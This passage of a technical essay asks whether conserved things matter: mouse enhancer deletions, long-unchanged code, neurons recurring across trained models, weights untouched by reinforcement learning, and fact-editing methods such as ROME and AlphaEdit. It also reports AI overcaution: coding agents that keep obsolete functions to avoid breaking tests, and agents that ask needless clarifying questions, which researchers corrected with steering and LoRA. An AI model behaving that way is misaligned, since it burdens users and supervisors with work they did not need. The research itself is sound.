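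Ahituv, Zhu and colleagues (2007), in *Deletion of Ultraconserved Elements Yields Viable Mice*, deleted four ultraconserved elements, one in each of four lines of mice. They chose enhancers near genes whose loss causes obvious harm, such as brain defects or early death. All four lines were healthy and fertile. The researchers found no significant difference in litter size, in body weight up to 10 weeks or in survival up to 25 weeks, and only a few small differences in 16 blood tests. They also found no notable sign of the specific defects that damage to the neighbouring genes would cause. "That was shocking—those mice should have been dead," the geneticist Diane Dickel said in Scientific American's *“Dark Matter” DNA Influences Brain Development*.

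The experiment could have missed many harmful effects. In one line, two of about 100 mice had only one kidney, compared with none of 30 normal littermates. If the deletion caused this defect in 2% of mice, a group of 30 would still have a more than even chance of containing no case, so the comparison reveals little. The general examination of tissues covered four mice from each line. Ahituv and colleagues warned that harm might appear only outside the laboratory or over more generations, and that other enhancers might be performing the same function. They concluded only that the mice did not need these elements to survive.

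Dickel and her colleagues followed up both possibilities in *Ultraconserved Enhancers Are Required for Normal Development* (2018). They deleted four ultraconserved enhancers near *Arx*, a gene that controls brain development, singly and in pairs. The mice were again viable and fertile, but nearly all the lines had neurological or growth abnormalities. *The hypothesis of ultraconserved enhancer dispensability overturned* (Elnitski and Ovcharenko, 2018) reports up to 15% lower body mass in some lines and a 62% loss of one type of brain neuron in others.

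Much of the difference from the 2007 results comes from better measurement. Ahituv and colleagues had also deleted an element next to *Arx* but saw nothing wrong in the brain. The later team chose where to look in the brain based on where each enhancer is normally active, as Berkeley Lab's *The Paradox of Ultraconserved Enhancers* (2021) explains. They found that several single deletions were harmful. *Further Delineation of Duplications of ARX Locus Detected in Male Patients* lists altered numbers of certain neurons after the loss of one enhancer, a misshapen hippocampus (a region important for memory) after the loss of another, and poor growth after the loss of a third.

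Redundancy explains some of the rest. Mice that lacked two particular enhancers had more severe defects than mice that lacked only one of them, and deleting pairs significantly reduced the activity of *Arx*. The effect is clearer for some less strictly conserved enhancers. Elnitski and Ovcharenko describe experiments on limb development in which deleting single enhancers did not change the skeleton, but deleting pairs caused extra digits or changed the length of the thigh bone. The damage was greater in mice that also had only one working copy of the gene concerned. *Chromatin profiling identifies chondrocyte-specific Sox9 enhancers important for skeletal development* reports a similar case in cartilage, where losing either of two enhancers had no significant effect on the gene they control, but mice that lost both were dwarfs.

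The two sets of mouse experiments are consistent, because whether the elements are dispensable depends on which behaviour must be kept. Mice can survive in a laboratory without them but need them for normal brain development. Natural selection can also act on harm that is too small to detect in a laboratory. If a mutation reduces its carriers' number of offspring by 1% in each generation, then after 500 generations the ratio of carriers to other animals will be less than 1% of its starting value. A test on a few dozen mice has almost no chance of detecting a 1% difference in fertility.

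Conservation of a whole element also doesn't mean that every letter in it matters. Snetkova and colleagues changed 1,547 letters across 23 ultraconserved enhancers and tested the altered versions in mouse embryos. Nineteen enhancers kept their normal activity in at least one altered version, and ten did so with 5% of their letters changed. They then put two versions of one enhancer, each with 5% of its letters changed, into living mice. One version had no visible effect on the brain, and the other raised the density of a type of neuron by 21%, much as deleting the enhancer had done. The function of these enhancers still doesn't explain why their sequences are identical across species.

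These experiments give programmers a reason to test each particular edit, because a function may be critical as a whole while most edits to it are harmless, and a harmful edit may look as small as a harmless one. If a long-lived function seems dispensable, the programmer can also repeat the test with another part of the system already failing, as the limb experiments did by using mice that already had a weakened gene.

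### Other reasons that code stays the same

Much code goes unchanged for years. In 2010 LWN, a news site about Linux, used version control to find the last release in which each line of the kernel had changed. About 31% of the lines had not changed for nearly five years, even though the kernel is one of the most actively developed programs in the world. Some of those lines were surely critical, but it is unlikely that nearly a third of the kernel stayed the same because changing it would have done harm.

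Code often goes unchanged because nobody uses it. Programmers have no reason to fix or extend a function that never runs, so it can look perfectly conserved. Skarlinski's score partly corrects for this, because a function without callers gets few trials and a low rank. It works less well when a function has callers that are also unused. A company-wide clean-up that edits every file will still alter those callers, and each edit counts as a trial that the unused function survived.

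Programmers also leave code alone because they are afraid to change it. If the online shop's programmers don't understand `price_item`, they may add a discount by adjusting its result in `cart_total`, `invoice` and `refund`. The score counts these edits as evidence that `price_item` is well conserved, although the programmers would have changed it if they had dared. Their fear may be justified if an earlier change to the function caused an expensive failure. The commits alone don't show whether it is, but old bug reports and discussions of the code might.

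A rule may also forbid changes. A team may have promised outside users not to alter an interface, or a regulator may require a new approval for every edit. Some files are copies of another project's code, which the team updates only as a whole. Other files are generated by a tool, so programmers edit the tool's input instead, and the useful change history is the input's.

Finally, the code may be finished. `get_path_param_names` does one narrow task with a single line of logic. Skarlinski suggests that utilities last because their requirements are easy to capture in full and they are outside the parts of a program that grow with new features. Such a function would be easy to replace with an equivalent one, even though deleting it would break its callers.

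Protecting stable code makes these explanations harder to tell apart. Suppose a team forbids changes to `get_path_param_names` because it scores 0.82, and programmers then edit its callers 50 more times. The score rises to 0.91, but the team has learned nothing new about what a change would break.

### Older code has fewer known defects

There is better evidence for a different reason to leave old code alone, which is that it tends to contain fewer faults than new code. Google (2024) argued that security vulnerabilities in a codebase decay exponentially. If the average vulnerability survives for $\lambda$ years before someone fixes it, the density of vulnerabilities in code of age $t$ is

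$$\text{density}(t) = \text{density}(0)\; e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Google calculated that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities than new code. The higher figure is based on an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years in its own Android and Chromium (browser) projects. The lower one uses lifetimes from *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022), a study of 11 open-source projects. According to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*, vulnerabilities in those projects lasted four years on average, but about two years in Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted connections. By Google's formula, five-year-old code would have 12 times fewer vulnerabilities than new code in Chromium, but only half as many in OpenSSL. Age is therefore a much better sign of quality in some projects than in others.

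These averages include only vulnerabilities that somebody found. A low count in old code could mean that few faults are left or that few people are looking. The Shape of Code's *Lifetime of coding mistakes in the Linux kernel* (2025) found that, across 53 kernel releases, most pre-release fixes came in the first few days of work and the rate then fell roughly exponentially. According to the post, the pattern should differ after release, because far more people then run the code and report faults.

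*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* offers some evidence that code matures. Vulnerable code had a shorter lifetime than other code, and in some projects the gap widened over time. But the average age of the vulnerabilities developers fixed each year rose as the codebases aged, so developers were still finding vulnerabilities in old code.

Code improves with age because people find and fix its faults. A ten-year-old function with a dozen bug fixes has had some of its faults removed, while one with no edits may never have been read carefully. Ranking functions by how little they have changed would put the unedited function first, even though the decline in vulnerabilities as code ages is evidence in favour of the repaired one.

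Google used the decline in vulnerabilities as code ages to decide what to rewrite. Memory-safety faults, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, accounted for 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019. The Android team began writing new code in languages that prevent these faults and left most of the old code in place, except for bug fixes. By 2024 the share had fallen to 24%, although most of the code was still in unsafe languages. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that it fell below 20% in 2025. Google expected this result because the remaining unsafe code was getting older, and concluded that rewriting all of it was unnecessary.

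The fall in Android is consistent with the decay but doesn't prove it, since Google was also improving the safety of its old code in other ways. Still, the argument is useful because it doesn't depend on whether a component is critical. Any substantial edit replaces code that has survived years of use with code that hasn't been used yet. That is a risk to weigh against the benefit of the edit, whether the function is trivial or vital. The risk is smaller if a compiler or good tests can catch the faults the edit is likely to introduce.

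### Keeping code that nobody needs

The same evidence strongly supports deleting unused code. Vulnerabilities become fewer as code ages, but deleting the code removes all of them at once. Faults in unused code may also persist longer, because no users run into them and report them. A team that treats code as important because it rarely changes will keep this unused code.

Usage records are a better guide than edit history to whether code can be deleted, and Google and Meta rely on them when they delete unused code automatically. A function that hasn't changed in eight years is a poor candidate for deletion if it runs a million times a day, but a good candidate for a trial shutdown if there is no record of it running and it isn't meant for emergencies.

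Common tests of coding agents, such as SWE-bench Verified, do little to discourage the error. An agent loses nothing by leaving an obsolete function in place or writing a new version beside it, but risks breaking a test if it deletes the function. To measure excessive caution, a benchmark would need to include code known to be unnecessary and score both how much of it the agent removes and how much the agent breaks. Bilal and colleagues' hand-made reference for debloating tools could serve as a model.

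## Whether neurons that recur across trained models are the important ones

Researchers can look for conserved neurons, even though a trained network has no edit history like a codebase's, by training the same design several times from different random starting weights and checking which neurons appear in every copy. As with conserved DNA, the reasoning is that if separate training runs keep producing the same neuron, the model probably needs it. The copies have no common ancestor, so a useless neuron can't recur by inheritance, as a settings file does when every project starts from one template. But the copies share a design and a training text, and either could produce the same neuron every time even if the model doesn't need it.

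### Matching neurons between models

Training can put the same function anywhere in a layer, so neuron 500 in one trained copy of a model need not correspond to neuron 500 in another. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) therefore ran all the copies on the same text and compared each neuron with every neuron in the other copies to find the one whose activations correlated best with its own.

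A high correlation doesn't prove that the two neurons match. Two models may hold the same information but divide it among their neurons differently, and with tens of thousands of candidates, one of them may come close by chance. To allow for this, the researchers multiplied each layer's activations in the other model by a random matrix, which is roughly a rotation. The result is a set of random mixtures of neurons that hold the same information as before, although no mixture corresponds to a single neuron. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

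$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big)$$

where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}$ is the correlation with mixture $j$. Suppose two neurons each have a best match of 0.8. If the first correlates at most 0.2 with any mixture, its excess is 0.6, and the other model has a real counterpart. If the second correlates 0.7 with some mixture, its excess is only 0.1, because a random mixture does nearly as well as the best neuron.

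Gurnee and colleagues used five copies of each model and 100 million tokens of text, and called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In GPT-2 Medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 Small but 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

The most common type of universal neuron responds to a single word or part of a word, and most neurons of this type are in the first two layers. Universal neurons tend to have large weights and activate rarely. Many have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 that respond to the start of a text. Gurnee and colleagues suggest several explanations for the duplicates, including that some are left over from earlier in training, when they were useful. Those neurons would recur across models but be dispensable.

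### Removing the universal neurons

The correlation measures what a neuron responds to, which is a poor guide to how removing it would affect the model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removal directly. They measured activations on 5 million tokens in five copies of GPT-2 Small at three points in training. They counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation with one other copy passed the threshold, whereas Gurnee and colleagues had averaged over four.

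| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

More than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers the figure was above 90%. If the label were assigned at random at each checkpoint, only about 6% would keep it. But each checkpoint continues from the previous one's weights, so neurons carry their properties forward. The persistence shows that these neurons settle early, but it doesn't show that they are important, because a useless neuron could settle early too.

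The researchers then set all the universal neurons to zero. The model's predictions shifted substantially, while removing non-universal neurons changed them very little.

The control in this experiment is hard to accept as described. The paper reports removing all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total (nearly 35,000). GPT-2 Small would then have worked almost normally with only 6% of its MLP neurons left. By comparison, when Qin and colleagues removed less than 1% of the neurons in Llama-3.2-1B at random, average perplexity rose about sixfold. Either the control set was much smaller than the wording implies or there was an error.

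A fair control would remove the same number of neurons, with similarly large weights, from the same layers. The layers need to match because removing universal neurons from the first layer did far more damage than removing them from any other. Removing universal neurons also did more damage than removing other neurons within each layer, so depth is probably not the whole explanation, but that comparison didn't remove equal numbers of neurons either. If the weights don't match, the experiment may show only that neurons with large weights matter, which an engineer can check without training a second model.

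Zero ablation is a smaller problem here than usual because most universal neurons have activations near zero on most tokens. A more serious limitation is that the experiment removed near-duplicates together. A neuron with several duplicates might be harmless to remove alone, and the results don't show how often this is true. They may also not hold for models much larger than GPT-2 Small.

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) ran an older experiment with a better control in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained 18 networks, most of them to translate English into one of five languages, and ranked the 500 neurons in one layer by each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another network. In an English–Spanish network, setting the top 50 to zero lowered the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations, out of 100) by 15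 to 20 points, compared with 2 to 3 points for the bottom 50.

Both sets were the same size and came from the same layer, so this is good evidence that recurrence can predict damage. But the comparison covers only the two ends of the ranking, and the networks used a design that transformers have since replaced. Bau and colleagues also ranked directions, which are combinations of neurons, by how well they matched across networks. Removing just five of the top directions lowered the score by 15 points, so much of the shared information was probably spread over many neurons.

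### Heads that recur less can matter more

Results for attention heads suggest the opposite. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 50 copies of most of their 26 small model designs, and five copies of each version of GPT-2 Small. They matched heads across copies by comparing which tokens each head attended to. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of the best matches was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth.

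They then removed heads one at a time and measured perplexity. In later layers, removing a head that recurred less tended to raise perplexity more than removing others in the same layer. The correlations were small and noisy, so this doesn't establish that less recurrent heads matter more, but it is a reason not to treat a head as dispensable just because other trained copies of the model lack it.

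Duplicates may explain part of the conflict. A head with a near-twin in every copy has more chances of a good match, so it looks more stable. Removing it alone may also do little harm, because its twin remains. Nandan and colleagues removed all the universal neurons at once, so duplicates could not hide the damage in the same way.

Recurrence also depends on how the copies were trained. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of copies with weight decay, which discourages large weights. In the deeper models, heads recurred considerably more, but perplexity hardly changed. A training setting that barely affects how well a model works can therefore raise a head's recurrence score.

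### A shared core that cannot do the task alone

Researchers can also keep the model fixed, vary the inputs and see which parts of a circuit recur. Makou and colleagues did this with a copying task, in which the model receives a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C again, and has to predict D. They searched for circuits under five conditions, four using tokens from a single frequency band, ranging from fairly rare to very common, and one using a mixture of all four bands. The core is the set of connections that the search selected in all five.

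| Model | Circuit connections in the core | Circuit accuracy recovered by the core alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 73.7% | 71.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 50.7% | 66.9% |
| Pythia-410m | 36.4% | 53.3% |
| Pythia-1b | 38.9% | 44.7% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 27.2% | 13.7% |

(Pythia-70m is poor at the task even when intact, so its 71.4% is a share of a low score.)

The core contained most of the heads already known to carry out copying, so recurrence picked out parts that matter. Yet in the largest model, the core recovered less than a seventh of the circuit's accuracy, probably because some connections are redundant. Suppose a task needs connection A and either B or C. A search that deletes whatever seems unnecessary may keep A and B for rare words but A and C for common ones, so only A recurs, and it can't do the task alone.

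Requiring a connection to appear in at least three of the five conditions, instead of all five, closed at least 99% of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model but the smallest. When the search was repeated on the same kind of input in Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three repeats, but the circuits worked about equally well on each other's test data. A connection that appears in one circuit but not another may be one of several routes, of which the model needs at least one.

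### Weights that barely move in fine-tuning

Another possible sign of conservation is that fine-tuning leaves some weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6–15% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples.

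Two training runs can update many of the same weights without changing them in the same way. When the researchers changed only the random seed, about 60% of the weights updated in one run were also updated in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates to the same layer in two reinforcement-learned models were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in unrelated directions.

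Engineers can't tell which weights are safe to modify just from which ones training left unchanged. Reinforcement learning did not change 86% of the weights in DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Protecting them all as critical because training preserved them would leave little to edit, and deleting them all as dispensable because training didn't use them would destroy the model.

Many of these weights did move, but rounding hid the change. Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated that this format rounds away changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A typical reinforcement learning step, about 0.000003, is large enough to change a stored weight of 0.0005, but a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 such steps in the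 same direction before its stored value changes. They found that about 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% showed no change after it. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also found that few weights seem unmoved in 32-bit precision.

Rounding could also explain why Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no updates to the layer-normalisation weights, which scale the residual stream before it enters each layer. These weights start training at 1, and at that value they would need about 1,300 steps in one direction to change visibly. They are not dispensable, because setting them to zero would cut the layer off from the stream.

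Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured the share of unchanged weights with a test suited to bfloat16 and got 36–92%. When they raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had seemed unchanged did change. But they argue that rounding isn't the only cause, because reinforcement learning also tends to avoid "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. Earlier work found that altering these weights sharply damages reasoning.

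Principal weights also tend to be large, so rounding may explain some of this avoidance. A training experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence. They froze the principal and large weights and trained the rest, about 70% of the total, and the result closely matched that of ordinary training. Training only the principal weights gave the worst result of the options they tried. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without changing the weights whose loss would most harm the model.

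A weight may have stayed the same for several reasons, each with different consequences for someone who wants to remove it.

| Why the weight did not move | Is it safe to remove? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The updates were too small to store | Unknown, and large weights are the most affected | Compare 32-bit copies |
| It was already near its best value | Probably not | Measure curvature or Fisher information |
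| The training text never used it | Perhaps for that text, but not for others | Measure gradients on other text |
| Updates in opposite directions cancelled | Unknown | Average the squared gradients |
| Nothing depends on it | Yes | Remove it and test widely |

The third case is easy to mistake for the last. If an engineer trains a model only on mathematics, a weight that matters only for French may get no gradient. Judging by Miahi and Belilovsky's measurements, this is rare, so most unmoved weights probably belong in the other rows.

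### When recurrence helps to rank candidates

Recurrence is most useful for deciding which components to test first, and only when comparing components of the same kind in the same layer. If two neurons look equally suitable for removal and one has close counterparts in several other trained copies of the model, that one warrants more careful testing, along with any near-duplicates. Neurons without counterparts still need testing. About 94% of GPT-2 Small's neurons are not universal at the usual threshold, and the model could hardly work with all of them removed.

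The method also requires several copies of a model, each trained from scratch. Researchers have published such sets for small models, but developers of large models seldom release more than one copy. Removing the candidate neurons and measuring the damage takes far less compute than training the extra copies.

Repeating a search on one model takes much less compute than training another. An engineer who uses an automated method to find a circuit can run it several times and keep the connections that appear in most runs. Makou and colleagues found that this raised accuracy by about five percentage points. Keeping only the connections that appear in every run would leave alternative routes out of the circuit, and the engineer might then delete all of them from the model.

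## Choosing where to edit a network and protecting the rest

Engineers often want to correct one outdated fact or unwanted behaviour without changing the rest of a model. They usually try to find the component that holds the fact and then change it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of more than 200 papers around this sequence. The approach assumes that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it, but experiments give that assumption little support.

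### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a search method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run is normal, and the experimenter records every activation. The second run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model usually fails to predict "Seattle". The third run keeps the noise but restores the original activation at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes more likely again, that activation carried information about the fact.

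Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's name lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the original residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

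They built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), on this conclusion. ROME treats the down-projection matrix $W$ of one MLP layer as a lookup table. The activations that enter the matrix are a key $k$, which identifies the subject, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. To change a fact, ROME averages the subject's key over 50 random opening texts. It then uses gradient descent to find a value $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes the matrix to

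$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1} k}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$, so the layer now returns the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text, and its inverse makes the change smaller along directions that are common in ordinary text.

### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

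ROME works well, which seems to confirm the tracing results. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the connection one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, edited each at nine different layers, and scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{before}}(\text{new answer})}$$

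Once the layer is known, tracing results add almost nothing to predictions of how well ROME will edit a fact. If tracing found the right place to edit, a fact's edit score would be highest at the layers where tracing locates it. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's edit scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

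These two percentages are less informative than they look. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so the layer explains so much of the variation mainly because edits to the last layer did worse, and little was left for tracing to explain. The repeats are better evidence, because Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. On average the layer alone explained 58.5% of the variation in success, and tracing results never added more than 3.2%. Tracing helped most clearly with fine-tuning on an artificial task, in which the model had to give the right answer despite the same noise that causal tracing uses.

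One explanation is that an edit at one layer can override what the other layers contribute, since they all add to the same residual stream. Hase and colleagues write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. Hase and colleagues also give a reason to doubt their own hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so it ought to matter where information enters the stream.

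They also suggest that tracing and editing involve different questions. Tracing shows where information about the fact passes through the intact model, while editing depends on where a new signal would have the most useful effect. Khemais showed the same difference between removing a component and replacing it. Editing five layers at once did not bring success closer to the tracing results, and neither did testing only facts that tracing had placed in a few layers. The results therefore poorly fit the simpler explanation that facts are spread over several layers while ROME edits only one.

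Causal tracing is still useful for coarser choices. ROME works better on average when it edits at the subject's last token than at other tokens, and edits to MLP layers work better than edits to attention layers. The experiments covered short English statements and models of at most 6 billion weights, so they don't rule out a closer connection for other behaviours or for larger models.

### Training only the located layers

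In *Human Interventions as Labels* (October 2026), Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe studied agents with a habit of asking needless questions, such as "Which draft do you mean?" when there is only one. In each of five models, they found a direction in the residual stream that affects whether the agent asks or acts. A strong shift along this direction turned 72–100% of the needless questions into actions. A milder shift changed 12–20% in four of the models and 75% in the fifth. The same milder shift along a random direction changed at most one question in 74.

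They then tried to make the correction permanent with LoRA, which trains small additions to existing matrices. One version trained only a band of layers around the located point, and the other trained all layers on the same data. To pass, a version had to at least halve both the number of times a simulated supervisor stepped in and the supervisor's total workload. It also had to keep nearly all the agent's justified questions and its general ability.

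| Model | Runs passed, located layers only | Runs passed, all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In Qwen, training only the located layers was clearly better than training all layers, which made the agent drop too many justified questions. In Gemma, the narrow version never asked anything, even when the request was ambiguous. Gemma could not learn the correction at all with a band of three layers, and with 8 to 12 it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of its 26 layers to learn to ask only when necessary, whereas Qwen needed only 8 of 36. Training a narrow band may therefore teach a model a new behaviour without teaching it when to use that behaviour.

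The main comparison doesn't include a band of the same width elsewhere in the network, so it can't separate the effect of location from that of training fewer layers. Zavattari and colleagues also set two rules in advance to predict which version would perform better, one based on the geometry of the located direction and the other on its depth. Both rules failed on new models, so an engineer currently has to train both versions and compare them.

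Sometimes the fault is in the program surrounding the model rather than in its weights. The researchers had first planned to study agents that repeated a question the user had already answered, which happened in 45–67% of episodes. In the two models they retested, the agents stopped doing this when the surrounding program showed them their own earlier question. Even when the weights are responsible, an engineer may not have to change them. On Qwen, a program that shifted the stream only when the model was about to ask a needless question cut total failures by 74–83%, and engineers can switch that program off.

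### Writing into a spare component

If finding a fact doesn't show where to change it, an editor can look for a place where a new signal persists through the rest of the network. *Through the Looking Glass* measured this in a model built like GPT-2 Small. A signal added before the second layer kept only about a tenth of its direction by the end of the network, while one added in the last third kept up to eight tenths, except at the final layer, where signals survived less well. This fits the finding that ROME did worst at the last layer of GPT-J, and would help explain why the choice of layer matters more than the location of the old fact.

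The paper then wrote a new association into a single spare neuron, calculating both halves from the existing weights. The intended word rose from 578th to first place in the model's predictions, and the loss on other text increased by 0.25%. A rank-one update like ROME's increased that loss about forty times as much just to bring the word into the top ten. The paper also made an edit conditional on a certain word occurring earlier in the text. It did this by adding an attention head that marks the word and a neuron two layers later that detects the mark.

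These results come from one small model, and the 0.25% is only an average. The method also depends on finding a neuron that is really spare and not a backup for another.

### Using an edit to find the fact

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, edited a fact first and then looked for what changed, which reverses the usual order. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the MLP layers with a large set of learned features, few of them active at once. In one example, they edited Gemma-2-2B to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A feature that responds to phrases such as "Louvre Museum in Paris" disappeared, and features connected with Caesar, Romulus and the popes appeared.

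The raw comparison flags far too many features. Across 500 edits, it counted 94.4% of the features in the edited model's graph as having appeared. Keeping only features that changed more than they did on prompts about unedited facts reduced this to 14.0%. One high-ranking feature in the Eiffel Tower example also ranked high in 12 of the 25 edits examined, most of them unrelated, so it probably reflects the editing method rather than the edited fact.

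Friedman and Song tested the selected features by forcing them on or off in the unedited model. Over 24 edits, intervening on the top 5% of the features that had appeared raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their ordinary influence on the answer. Ranking by ordinary influence did about as well or better at suppressing the old answer. After the edit, the transcoder also imitated the model less accurately, specifically on prompts about the edited fact.

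They warn that "a localization can be wrong and still look convincing", because readable labels can make people think they have found the mechanism when they may have found only changes in an approximation of it. The tests on the unedited model guard against this better than the labels do, but they show which features affect an answer, not which weights an editor should change.

### Penalising changes to important weights

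Wherever the edit goes, the same weights also serve other behaviours. One way to protect those behaviours is to penalise changes to the weights they depend on. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proposed this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, for networks that learn one task after another. Applied to an edit, the method minimises

$$L_{\text{edit}}(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

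where $L_{\text{edit}}$ is the loss on the new fact, $F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$ (its average squared gradient) on text that represents the behaviour to keep, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Suppose an edit needs changes to two weights that add up to 1, and their Fisher information is 9 and 1. Splitting the change equally makes the sum in the penalty 2.5. Changing the first weight by 0.1 and the second by 0.9 reduces the sum to 0.9, the lowest possible value.

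The penalty is calculated separately for each weight, so it can discourage harmless changes. Suppose a layer has one output and two weights, and the input to protect is (0.8, 0.6). Changing the weights by (−0.6, 0.8) doesn't affect the output for this input, because the resulting changes of −0.48 and +0.48 cancel. If damage is measured by the squared error of the output, the two weights have Fisher information of 0.64 and 0.36, and the sum in the penalty is 0.46 instead of zero. Detecting that the change is harmless requires information about how the weights act together.

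### Keeping protected outputs unchanged

MEMIT, the successor to ROME, can edit thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Within each layer it takes account of how the weights act together, by adding the error on old facts to the error on new ones:

$$\lVert (W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1 \rVert^2 + \lVert (W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0 \rVert^2$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change to the matrix, $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold those of the facts to preserve. This is still a compromise, because the solution can damage some old facts to achieve better success on new ones.

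Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced the compromise with a constraint. Their method allows only changes in the null space of $K_0$, which consists of the changes that have no effect on any protected key. To find it, they collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. An eigenvector with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that no protected key uses. If the columns of $\hat{U}$ are these eigenvectors, then $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ projects any change onto the unused directions, and

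$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer's outputs for the protected keys therefore stay the same, however large the change is.

For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and one output. The protected key is (1, 0), and the edit has to raise the output for the key (0.8, 0.6) by 1. Without protection, the smallest change adds 0.8 to the first weight and 0.6 to the second. With protection, the first weight can't change, because the protected key's output depends on it. The whole increase must then come from the second weight, which has to rise by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.67.

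| Key | Output change without protection | Output change with protection |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), protected | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6), edited | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1), not on the list | 0.6 | 1.67 |

The protected output now stays the same, but the disturbance to the unlisted key has nearly tripled. This disturbance grows as the edited key gets closer to the protected one. If the edited key were (0.99, 0.14), the second weight would have to rise by about 7. Protecting (0, 1) as well would leave no direction in which to make the edit.

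A real matrix has thousands of input directions, which leaves more room for edits, but 100,000 facts will usually use every direction at least slightly. Fang and colleagues therefore treat any eigenvalue below 0.01 as zero, so the protection is approximate even for the listed facts.

AlphaEdit nevertheless did much better than MEMIT in their tests, though it still had many side effects. After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9% of the edited facts, compared with 65.7% under MEMIT. On questions about similar subjects, which the edits should not have affected, the right answer had the higher probability 89.5% of the time before editing. This fell to 67.9% with AlphaEdit's null-space constraint and 51.6% with MEMIT.

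### When a single edit destroys a model

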